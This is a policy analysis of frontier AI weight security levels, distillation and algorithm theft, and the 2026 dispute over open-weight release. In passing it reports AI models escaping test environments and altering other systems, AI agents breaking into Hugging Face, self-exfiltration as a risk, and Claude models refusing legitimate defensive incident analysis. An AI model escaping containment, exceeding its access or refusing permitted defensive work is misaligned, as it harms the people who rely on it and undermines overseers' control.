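| Machine | Chips that hide the weights from the computer they sit in and resist physical tampering | Current commercial chips fall short |
| Personnel | Five tiers of vetting and monitoring; two people present for critical work | Whether private vetting is good enough |
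| Supply chain | Inspection of suppliers and components; screening of all outside data | How to reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model |

A company could not serve the public from this network, because the draft allows no publicly accessible systems on it. The company would have to keep its best models for internal use or run the commercial versions under weaker protection. SL5 therefore mainly protects unreleased models. The misuse-focused camp, which also worries about models already on sale, would still need good security at lower levels.

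### Why preparation takes years

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft covers only the work that has to start years earlier. Builders have to put shielding into the walls, floor and ceiling during construction. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a final design to the factory, so customers must ask for them while the chip is being designed. A company also needs time to vet enough staff, and may need new legal powers or government contracts to vet them properly.

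Even this schedule may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, which is roughly when they think a company would need SL5. If both forecasts are right, some companies could have models that need SL5 before they have the buildings to secure them.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes that the US government test the technology in small pilot facilities, then build full-scale data centres that it would own and run with private partners. Like the Task Force, Nevo presents this as a way to have the option of SL5 later. Developing the tools costs money, but AI research slows only when companies start working under the restrictions. Preparing for SL5 is therefore much closer to a no-regret measure than operating at it, since a camp that thinks the threat exaggerated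 would regret some wasted money but not years of slower research.

### Where companies stand now

Estimates of companies' current security have risen only slightly since early 2024. Ladish put most leading companies between SL2 and SL3 then. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis written after the Mythos Preview breach, puts them at roughly SL3. All three are informal judgements by people outside the companies.

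Some companies have adopted individual SL4 measures. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some systems. It also limits outgoing data, but with network controls rather than the hardware SL4 calls for. Advanced measures do not prevent ordinary mistakes, however. In March 2026, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Neither mistake released any weights.

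Official standards are also at an early stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier AI data centres are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US government's standards institute, analyses threats and gaps in current security but offers only basic recommendations. Companies that the state laws require to consider recognised standards therefore have little official guidance on stopping nation-state attackers.

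### The cost in money and speed

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a large sum even for the leading companies, but a possible one for an industry in which investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. Nevo doubts that companies will pay it voluntarily, partly because others would bear much of the harm from a security failure. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, this would not reduce the developer's peacetime profits.

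The slowdown in research is harder to estimate and could matter more. Thiergart said in 2025 that the strict separation of information typical of US government security programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. US clearances also take too long for the industry, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. To limit the slowdown, the SL5 draft lets researchers run experimental code in closed environments outside the enclaves.

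The draft could also hinder training because it bans direct network links between enclaves. A company that trains one model across several sites would have to carry large data transfers between them on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible. There seems to be no published measurement of how much SL5 would slow research overall. Aschenbrenner's figure of 10% was an illustration, and the slowdown could be much greater for a company that depends on training across sites.

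### Can a file in daily use be kept from an intelligence service?

Sceptics think a top intelligence service would get the weights despite the requirements. Companies cannot lock a model away like a nuclear warhead, because it is valuable only while it is running. Thousands of employees and contractors use it, as do even more AI agents, and an attacker needs only one route to the weights that the company has failed to block. Companies also have no time to move their supply chains home, as Thiergart concedes, and background checks cannot identify which honest employees a foreign state will later threaten. Nevo, who wants to attempt SL5, says no existing facility can make full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states.

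The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows what such attackers can do. It involved no model weights. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, though North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account:

- In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
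- In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
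- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

The attack supports the sceptics because the attackers recovered after being caught and got in by deceiving people with legitimate access. AI companies also give internal AI tools access to important systems and employ engineers who look for new jobs.

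But weights are harder to steal than cryptocurrency in one respect, because a thief has to move terabytes of data, whereas a short instruction can transfer any amount of cryptocurrency. A cap on outgoing data would not have saved Binance, but it could make a theft of weights take months instead of four minutes. However, victims of a weight theft have much less chance of undoing it, because nobody can freeze a copied file. By contrast, about $2.85 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

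The sceptics also overlook the difference between using a model and having access to its weights. In the SL5 design, thousands of people can send requests to a model, but only a small, closely watched group can enter the places where the weights are stored. This removes much of the exposure the sceptics describe, though theft remains possible.

Thiergart's more modest reply to them is that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive. Suppose an attempt on a weakly protected company costs $10 million and works half the time, while an attempt on a well-protected one costs $1 billion and works one time in ten. A successful theft would then cost an average of $20 million from the first company and $10 billion from the second. The probabilities are invented, but the budgets are RAND's upper limits for the attacks that SL4 and SL5 address. Even the top cyber powers can mount only a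 few of the largest operations a year, so an attack on an AI company would also have to compete with their other priorities.

Raising the price of stealing model weights helps some camps more than others. It gives the misuse-focused camp almost everything it needs, because criminals would give up long before the price reached $10 billion. The national-security camp gains from every theft that is delayed or abandoned. The misalignment-focused camp gains the least if its worst fears are right, since a single successful theft by a careless government might cause a disaster.

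Governments could also try to discourage theft by threatening to punish it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. A national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage ranked first in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Gekker and colleagues also conclude that states pose threats no company can handle alone. Some of the team disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing, and several of the paper's recommendations could bring that company business. Deterrence is also limited because a government can punish a theft only if it discovers the theft and knows who did it.

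### Distillation bypasses the vault

Even perfect weight security would not stop a rival from training its own model on a hosted model's answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so each could have looked like an ordinary busy customer's.

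Distillation still gives a rival less than theft would. The rival has to pay to train a model that imitates only some of the original's abilities, and it can't start until it can use the original. A model that stays inside the company is hard for outsiders to distil, so weight security does the most good in the months between the end of training and release. This is partly why the SL5 draft calls for protecting a model's outputs as well as its weights.

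Congress has started to treat distillation as a separate security problem. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on an October House bill that would have NIST develop guidance on countering these attacks. One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants Congress to go further and pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and would also put Chinese companies implicated in distillation on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Hansen argues that this would give the United States more time to develop its models safely, which is close to the misalignment-focused camp's reason for guarding weights.

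Guidance could help companies recognise suspicious accounts, but it cannot remove the underlying problem, because a company that sells its model's answers has to show them to customers, and some customers will be working for a competitor. Stricter identity checks and limits on use would make large campaigns harder but would also inconvenience honest customers.

### Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights

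A rival can also steal the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, almost a threefold gain each year. A rival that stole several years of such improvements could train much better models on the chips it already has.

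The paper identifies 44 ways to steal insights and defines five security levels for protecting them, based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The insight levels build on the weight levels, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company can still choose a different level for each. For example, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights, it might aim to protect them from most state operations but protect its insights only from opportunistic hackers.

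Insights are hard to protect mainly because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated threats involving people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can accidentally give away a valuable idea at a conference, and no cap on outgoing data would prevent that.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need for their work. The two lowest levels require little more than good industry practice. The third adds formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme and divided networks. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than equivalent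 protection for weights, because they affect how everybody works every day.

Secrecy about methods can also obstruct outside oversight. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the removal left the public less able to judge how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. Securing weights rarely creates this conflict, because an evaluator can test a model without receiving the file. The misalignment-focused camp therefore has more reason to regret strict secrecy about methods than strict security for weights.

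### How quickly rivals catch up unaided

Rivals also make progress on their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates compare release dates, so they leave out any time a company uses a model privately before releasing it.

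A rival seven months behind may also be further behind in practical terms than one with the same delay in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024.

Another way to estimate the gap is to ask how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an existing model. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the rival can match today's leading model after t years, where r^t = 10. The answer depends heavily on r:

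- At the historical rate of about 3, catching up takes 25 months.
- At about 6, the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), it takes 15 months.
- At 16 to 60, the range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), it takes between 10 and 7 months.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, based its range on a quick analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025. Its figures are higher partly because they include post-training improvements. Some of the models it studied may also have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, in which case their progress was not entirely independent. All these calculations assume that the rival knows about the better methods and that its supply of chips does not grow.

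### Are weights still the right thing to guard?

Securing model weights may protect the wrong asset if most progress comes from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier informally estimated that algorithms accounted for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress.

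backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kaplan's figures are bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing power than outsiders thought, more organisations could train one once they know how. A reply on the forum points out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models and not all of them, so the very strongest may still have needed more.

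The figures also confirm that some leading models fall below the computing threshold in the state laws, so the weight clause may not cover them. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this but would be harder to apply before training is finished.

Even given Kaplan's statement, the weights are just as valuable to a thief. A finished model contains the benefit of every algorithm, chip and dataset used to build it, and the thief does not need to understand any of them. But how long the protection lasts depends on how much progress relies on methods. Where it relies mostly on them, a rival can build an equivalent model soon after the methods leak, and securing the weights then protects very little. The rival still needs chips for experiments, though, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

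The camps should therefore draw different conclusions. Criminals have little use for a training method that requires a large research team and thousands of chips, so the misuse-focused camp is right to concentrate on weights. The national-security camp has to protect insights too, because its adversary has the people and chips to use them. For the misalignment-focused camp, securing weights is still the most important protection against self-exfiltration, but it gives developers less extra time if the methods leak.

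### How many months does perfect security add?

Suppose a company finishes a leading model that a rival would need L months to match unaided. If the rival would otherwise steal the weights after T months, perfect weight security extends the company's exclusivity by L − T months, or not at all if the rival would already have caught up by then.

Security also slows progress. The 10% slowdown in Aschenbrenner's illustration would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a month of exclusivity is worth a month of progress, security breaks even when the chance of theft equals 1.2 divided by the months of exclusivity it adds.

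| Rival catches up unaided in | Months added if theft is immediate | Chance of theft needed to break even | Months added if theft comes after 3 months | Chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 30% | 1 | Cannot break even |
| 8 months | 8 | 15% | 5 | 24% |
| 18 months | 18 | 7% | 15 | 8% |

Weight security gains a lot of time for the effort if rivals are 18 months behind, but little if they are four months behind and would take a while to steal the model anyway. Distillation and stolen insights reduce the gain because they help rivals catch up without the weights. If distillation lets a rival catch up in eight months instead of 18, perfect weight security delays it by at most eight months.

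The relevant row also differs between camps. The misuse-focused camp should look at how far open-weight models trail, since criminals can download them for free. They trail by an estimated three months, which is shorter than the figure in the top row. The national-security camp cares about the strongest rival state, and Chinese models trail by an estimated seven months, close to the figure in the middle row.

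The example treats every month of lead as equally valuable. A four-month lead could decide who stays ahead if the model can automate AI research, but it might matter little for an ordinary chatbot. The example also assumes a 10% slowdown. The measures up to SL3 probably cause a much smaller one, so they can be worthwhile even with a short lead. SL5 is justified only if the lead is long or the model is exceptionally important. A company can't wait for such a model to appear before deciding, because the Task Force's goal is to switch SL5 on within six months, and a rival four months behind would have caught up by then.

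## Whether securing weights means restricting open release

Most weight security requirements apply to weights that a developer wants to keep private. Some developers prefer to release theirs openly, as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have done with many of their models. A carelessly written requirement could make open release illegal, and supporters of weight security disagree about whether it should be.

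### How a duty of secrecy becomes a ban

The misuse-focused camp wants weights guarded because a thief can strip out a model's safeguards and the developer can never recall the copy. Both problems also arise when anyone can download the weights. A law requiring developers to keep weights secret above some capability level would ban open release above that level unless it contained an exception.

A duty to prevent unauthorised copying avoids this problem, because a developer that publishes its own model has authorised every copy. But the developer's consent doesn't protect the public, since a criminal can do as much damage with a published model as with a stolen one.

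Theft gives a model to one group, at least at first, while publication gives it to every criminal and government at once. Publication also gives it to the hospitals, banks and security companies that have to defend themselves, and lets them see what attackers now have. Anyone who wants strict protection against theft but no limits on open release has to argue that these benefits outweigh the risks of wider spread. They may do so for some models but not for more capable ones.

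### SB 1047 put both duties in one bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with theft and release separately. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The duties to secure a model and to be able to shut it down extended only to copies "controlled by the developer", so neither would have applied to copies that other people had downloaded. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed the shutdown duty in this way after open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

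Another clause barred developers from making a model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The clause applied to both open and closed models, but developers of open models would have found it much harder to satisfy. Developers had to consider modified copies as well as the original, including copies that others had cheaply fine-tuned, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. A company that hosted its model could point to its filters and account monitoring, while one that published its weights would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without them.

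Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li were among the opponents. They feared that developers would stop publishing models because nobody can predict what strangers will do with them. The penalties gave them some reason to worry. If a violation caused injury or property damage, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For any model trained from scratch above the threshold, that maximum was at least $10 million.

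Supporters could answer that the bill did not ban open release as such, because it demanded reasonable care, not perfect foresight, and excluded harms from information an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. But a sufficiently capable open model would have failed the test, and no developer could tell in advance how capable a model had to be to fail.

*Position* (2025), a paper on open access for researchers, attributes the bill's defeat to criticism that it would harm innovation. Newsom's stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The defeat is therefore weak evidence about what politicians will accept on open release, though it showed later drafters how much opposition a release clause could attract.

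### The AI Diffusion Rule and the word "unreleased"

The federal export rule of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, did not restrict open models. Exporting a closed model's weights to many countries required a licence if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and was at least as powerful as the best open model. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

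The odd result was that a company would have needed a licence to copy a closed model to a data centre in one of those countries, but could have published the same file worldwide without one. The exception made sense only while open models were clearly weaker than the models the rule was meant to protect. The Trump administration dropped the rule before the exception was tested in practice.

SB 53 has a similar effect because its security clause, in the text that AGORA reproduces, covers only "unreleased" weights. A company that plans to publish a model has to explain how it protects the weights until release, after which the clause no longer applies.

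SB 53 does not define "unreleased", and the word could be read in two ways. Companies usually say they have "released" a model when they put it on sale, even if the weights never leave their servers, and SB 53 itself requires developers to publish each model's "release date". In that sense of the word, the clause would stop protecting a hosted model on the day customers could first use it. The more natural reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, so the duty lasts until the developer publishes them.

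SB 53 partly regulates open release. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it releases the weights. The developer cannot dismiss a danger because an open model already provides the same information, since the law disregards publicly available information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. But no clause forbids a release that the assessment shows to be dangerous.

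### Applying the EU clauses to three invented models

The European Code of Practice has the most carefully drafted exceptions. Its security commitment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, ends when a model's parameters "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". It also exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can already download.

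Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a general capability index, and three companies that have signed the Code each have a model that the Code covers.

| Invented model | Situation | Effect of the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed; scores 50 and is worse than the best open model at everything | Exempt from the security commitment |
| Birch | Scores 70; its developer plans to publish the weights in six months | Covered for six months, then released from the commitment |
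| Cedar | Closed; scores 50 overall but is better at hacking than any open model | Unclear |

Exempting Alder makes sense if theft is the only concern, because anyone can already download the model for free. It makes less sense if sabotage is a concern too. The security commitment also covers unauthorised access, so the exemption removes a duty that would help stop an intruder from tampering with Alder while thousands of businesses were using it. The national-security camp would have good reason to object to that.

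Once Birch's weights are public, other companies that signed the Code can also stop applying its security commitment to any of their closed models that are clearly inferior to Birch. This holds even if Birch's publisher is not a signatory or is based outside Europe, for example in Beijing or California. The wording makes no exception for leaks, so if a thief posted Birch's weights online, they would be publicly available for download and the duty to protect them would end.

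Cedar is a hard case because the clause does not specify how to compare two models. If the comparison uses overall scores, Cedar is exempt, even though stealing it would give criminals a hacking ability they cannot get for free. The clause would work better if signatories had to compare models separately on each serious danger and lost the exemption if their model was ahead on any of them.

The exceptions apply only to the security commitment, so the company must still judge Birch's overall risks acceptable before making the model available. The Code therefore covers theft and release separately, as SB 1047 did.

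### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

The argument over open release became urgent in July 2026. Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* on 12 July that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models, probably limited to Chinese models and government use. Lambert, who writes about and supports open models, expected officials to block or delay any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

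Four days later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said it beat every competitor except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving earlier efforts to keep Chinese models out of American companies. The Chinese-language site 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) summarised what Axios's sources said officials had considered:

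- putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List;
- issuing security notices that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
- allowing companies to use the models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for data leaks;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

Officials worried about stifling innovation had stopped the supply-chain plan the year before, but some of the strongest supporters of open markets had since left. According to Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, none of the measures was an outright ban, which would be nearly impossible to enforce against a downloadable file.

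Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he considered legitimate distillation fair and distinguished it from covert theft of American technology. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

On 24 July the industry replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which did not mention China. It opposed prohibiting open weights and warned against "premature restrictions". According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the letter began with 25 signatories and soon had more than 200. OpenAI and Google joined the next day, leaving Anthropic as the only major AI company that had not signed.

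Dario Amodei answered for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, a danger he said did not depend on whether anyone published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because the ban would cover legitimate businesses and criminals are unlikely to be among them. He proposed stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

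The dispute mixed the question of whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese open models with the question of whether any developer should be allowed to publish a very capable model. Only the second has much to do with weight security. Just Security noted that the administration favoured open models as long as American companies made them. Someone could support that position and still want American companies to keep their best weights secret.

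### What officials did next

On 4 August the administration told AI companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework, which the White House did not publish, defined covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also could not be used to restrict open models after release, according to a summary in AInauten News' *Trump's AI testing plan is limited and vague* (2026).

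Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models, which it exempted. Fortune (2026) observed that the exemption seemed to cover the models that worried Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought this was unavoidable because voluntary cooperation with developers "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.

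Federal policy has since been mixed. A White House technology strategy published in August named 15 critical areas but did not mention open weights (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

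Restrictions on chips and distillation may slow Chinese open releases more than any rule about releases would. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* reported in November that they could push both companies' next major models into 2027. The industry is still lobbying, and in early December a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

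### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Supporters of open release have a good recent example of its value to defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the company then worked out what had happened with the help of a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The July letter's signatories argue more generally that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability that will do what they ask.

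A closed developer could partly solve this by giving verified defenders a version with fewer safeguards. That would help large security companies, but a small company under attack may not have time to get verified. It would also have to rely on the developer to decide who counts as a defender.

Amodei's best counterargument is that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well. Giving defenders the same model would not help them much if attackers could act so much faster. In software, by contrast, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it within hours, although many organisations take months to install the repair.

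Open-model supporters answer that obstacles other than a lack of information stop people from making biological weapons. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists practical skill, laboratory access, materials and screening of orders for synthetic DNA among them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this for novices using models from mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists using much better models. The defensive case for openness is therefore fairly strong for cybersecurity and considerably weaker for biology, and a single rule for all open models would have to ignore that difference.

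### Competition

The economic case for open models is that no company can monopolise a model that anyone can download. Any company with servers can offer it, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Customers can also adapt the model and keep their data on their own machines, without worrying that a supplier will raise prices or withdraw the product. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left American buyers with higher prices and less choice.

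However, most of these benefits do not require publishing the most dangerous models. The letter's signatories recommend using efficient, specialised models for most work and keeping frontier-scale capability for "genuine frontier problems". A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes does not need a model that can break into a well-defended network. The best counterargument is that the threat of a strong open competitor also keeps down the price of the strongest closed models, and limiting open release would weaken that pressure.

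Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them servers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Lambert describes its campaign against distillation as an attempt to make the government protect its business. Amodei denies wanting protection from competition. These interests are a reason to distrust claims that one approach is better for everybody, though they don't determine whether either side's arguments are correct.

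### Irreversibility

Nobody in the dispute denies that publication is permanent. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that the danger extends beyond deliberate misuse, because ordinary users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for something else.

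Caution has an advantage because a company that delays publishing a model can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. A company that waits six months can meanwhile sell access to the model, see how people try to misuse it, and repair some of its weaknesses before anyone downloads a copy. Users lose six months of the benefits of openness, but that loss is usually smaller than a catastrophe would be.

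Opponents reply that the choice is rarely between an open model and none. If a comparable Chinese model is already online, an American company gains little safety by holding its own back. This is a good argument for any one release, but applied repeatedly it can justify releasing almost any model. If ten companies in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the last, each adds little to what was already available, yet the final model is about 63% more capable than the one they started from. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit on what it will release, as well as a comparison with existing models.

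### Research access

Researchers outside the major companies need weights to examine how a model works internally and to test how it behaves once altered. With a hosted model, they can see little more than its answers, and the company can withdraw it at any time, as OpenAI did with its research model after the Hugging Face break-in.

Some research, however, needs more than open weights. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that open weights let users run a model but not determine whether they can trust it or improve on it. For that, researchers also need the training data and code, which most companies keep secret even when they publish the weights.

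Those who would limit release say that most of this work can be done on less capable open models. *Position* proposes requiring companies to publish small "analog" models to stand in for their large ones. This would let outsiders do useful work without access to the most valuable weights. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the large models, which most need independent study.

### Each camp splits

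The misuse-focused camp is divided over whether open release helps attackers or defenders more. Several large security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, signed the July letter. Others emphasise how easily a bad actor can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such a request, but not that its answer would have worked.

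The national-security camp's concern about theft suggests that model weights should be kept secret. If it would be a disaster for China to steal an American model, it would also be a disaster to publish that model, since China could then download it. But some in the camp see openness as a way for the United States to gain influence. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner argues that if Washington restricts American open models, countries that want control over their own AI will build on Chinese ones. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and could end the United States' central position in AI.

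The two groups can partly agree, because a model can be useful to foreign businesses without being America's most capable. A company could publish its second-best model and guard its best. This becomes harder as Chinese open models improve, because American open models have to match them to attract users, and each improvement brings the American models closer to the ones whose weights the camp wants to keep secret.

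The camp focused on misalignment faces the most awkward choice. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open model that turns out to have dangerous goals. MacCarthy mentions a report by security researchers that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. But this camp also depends heavily on outside researchers who can look inside models. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, both signed the July letter. Some members also fear that secrecy will leave a few companies with too much power.

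### The same tests for open and closed models

Amodei and MacCarthy both want developers to test open and closed models in the same way before release. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and use the results to judge whether openness adds to the risk. He believes this is close to a consensus, since some industry proposals would also test the most capable models regardless of openness or country of origin.

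MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August framework, that plan would exempt the new model from government review, even though publishing the weights would make any fault harder to correct.

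Critics doubt that identical tests would give equal protection. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different security properties, so treating them identically would mostly create paperwork. This objection is right about tests of the finished product, because a model might pass with its refusals intact and become dangerous soon after someone removed them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. But the developer of a closed model can monitor customers who try this and cut them off, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

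Evaluators should therefore test each model in the form an attacker would have it. They should test an open model without safeguards. A closed model needs two tests, one with its safeguards to decide whether the company can sell access to it, and one without them to decide how well the company must guard its weights. The standard would be the same for everyone, but open models would fail more often. Supporters of open release may object that this amounts to a ban, and above some level of capability it would.

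A failed test also needs consequences. MacCarthy would outlaw models that fail, and points out that the law can be enforced against the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. This would stop most businesses from using a banned model, but not a determined criminal, because a single surviving copy can be copied without limit. The test is much more useful before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. The United States can require testing before publication from American companies, but not from Moonshot. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy suggests making the tests a condition of access to the American market, which would give China a reason to negotiate.

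### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer make a model more widely available only as evidence accumulates that the developer can manage the risks, rather than treat release as a choice between open and closed. When they wrote in July 2025, there was no widely accepted standard for deciding when to publish a model, so one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

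A developer might first keep the model inside the company, then sell hosted access, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them. It could stop at any stage if it found a serious problem. This order fits the argument from irreversibility because it puts the only permanent step last.

Tiered release is weakest when outsiders receive the weights. Meta's LLaMA leaked at this stage in 2023. Every university or company that holds a copy is another target for thieves, and few universities could meet SL3. Tiered release therefore needs either security requirements for recipients as well as the developer, or a way for researchers to examine the weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

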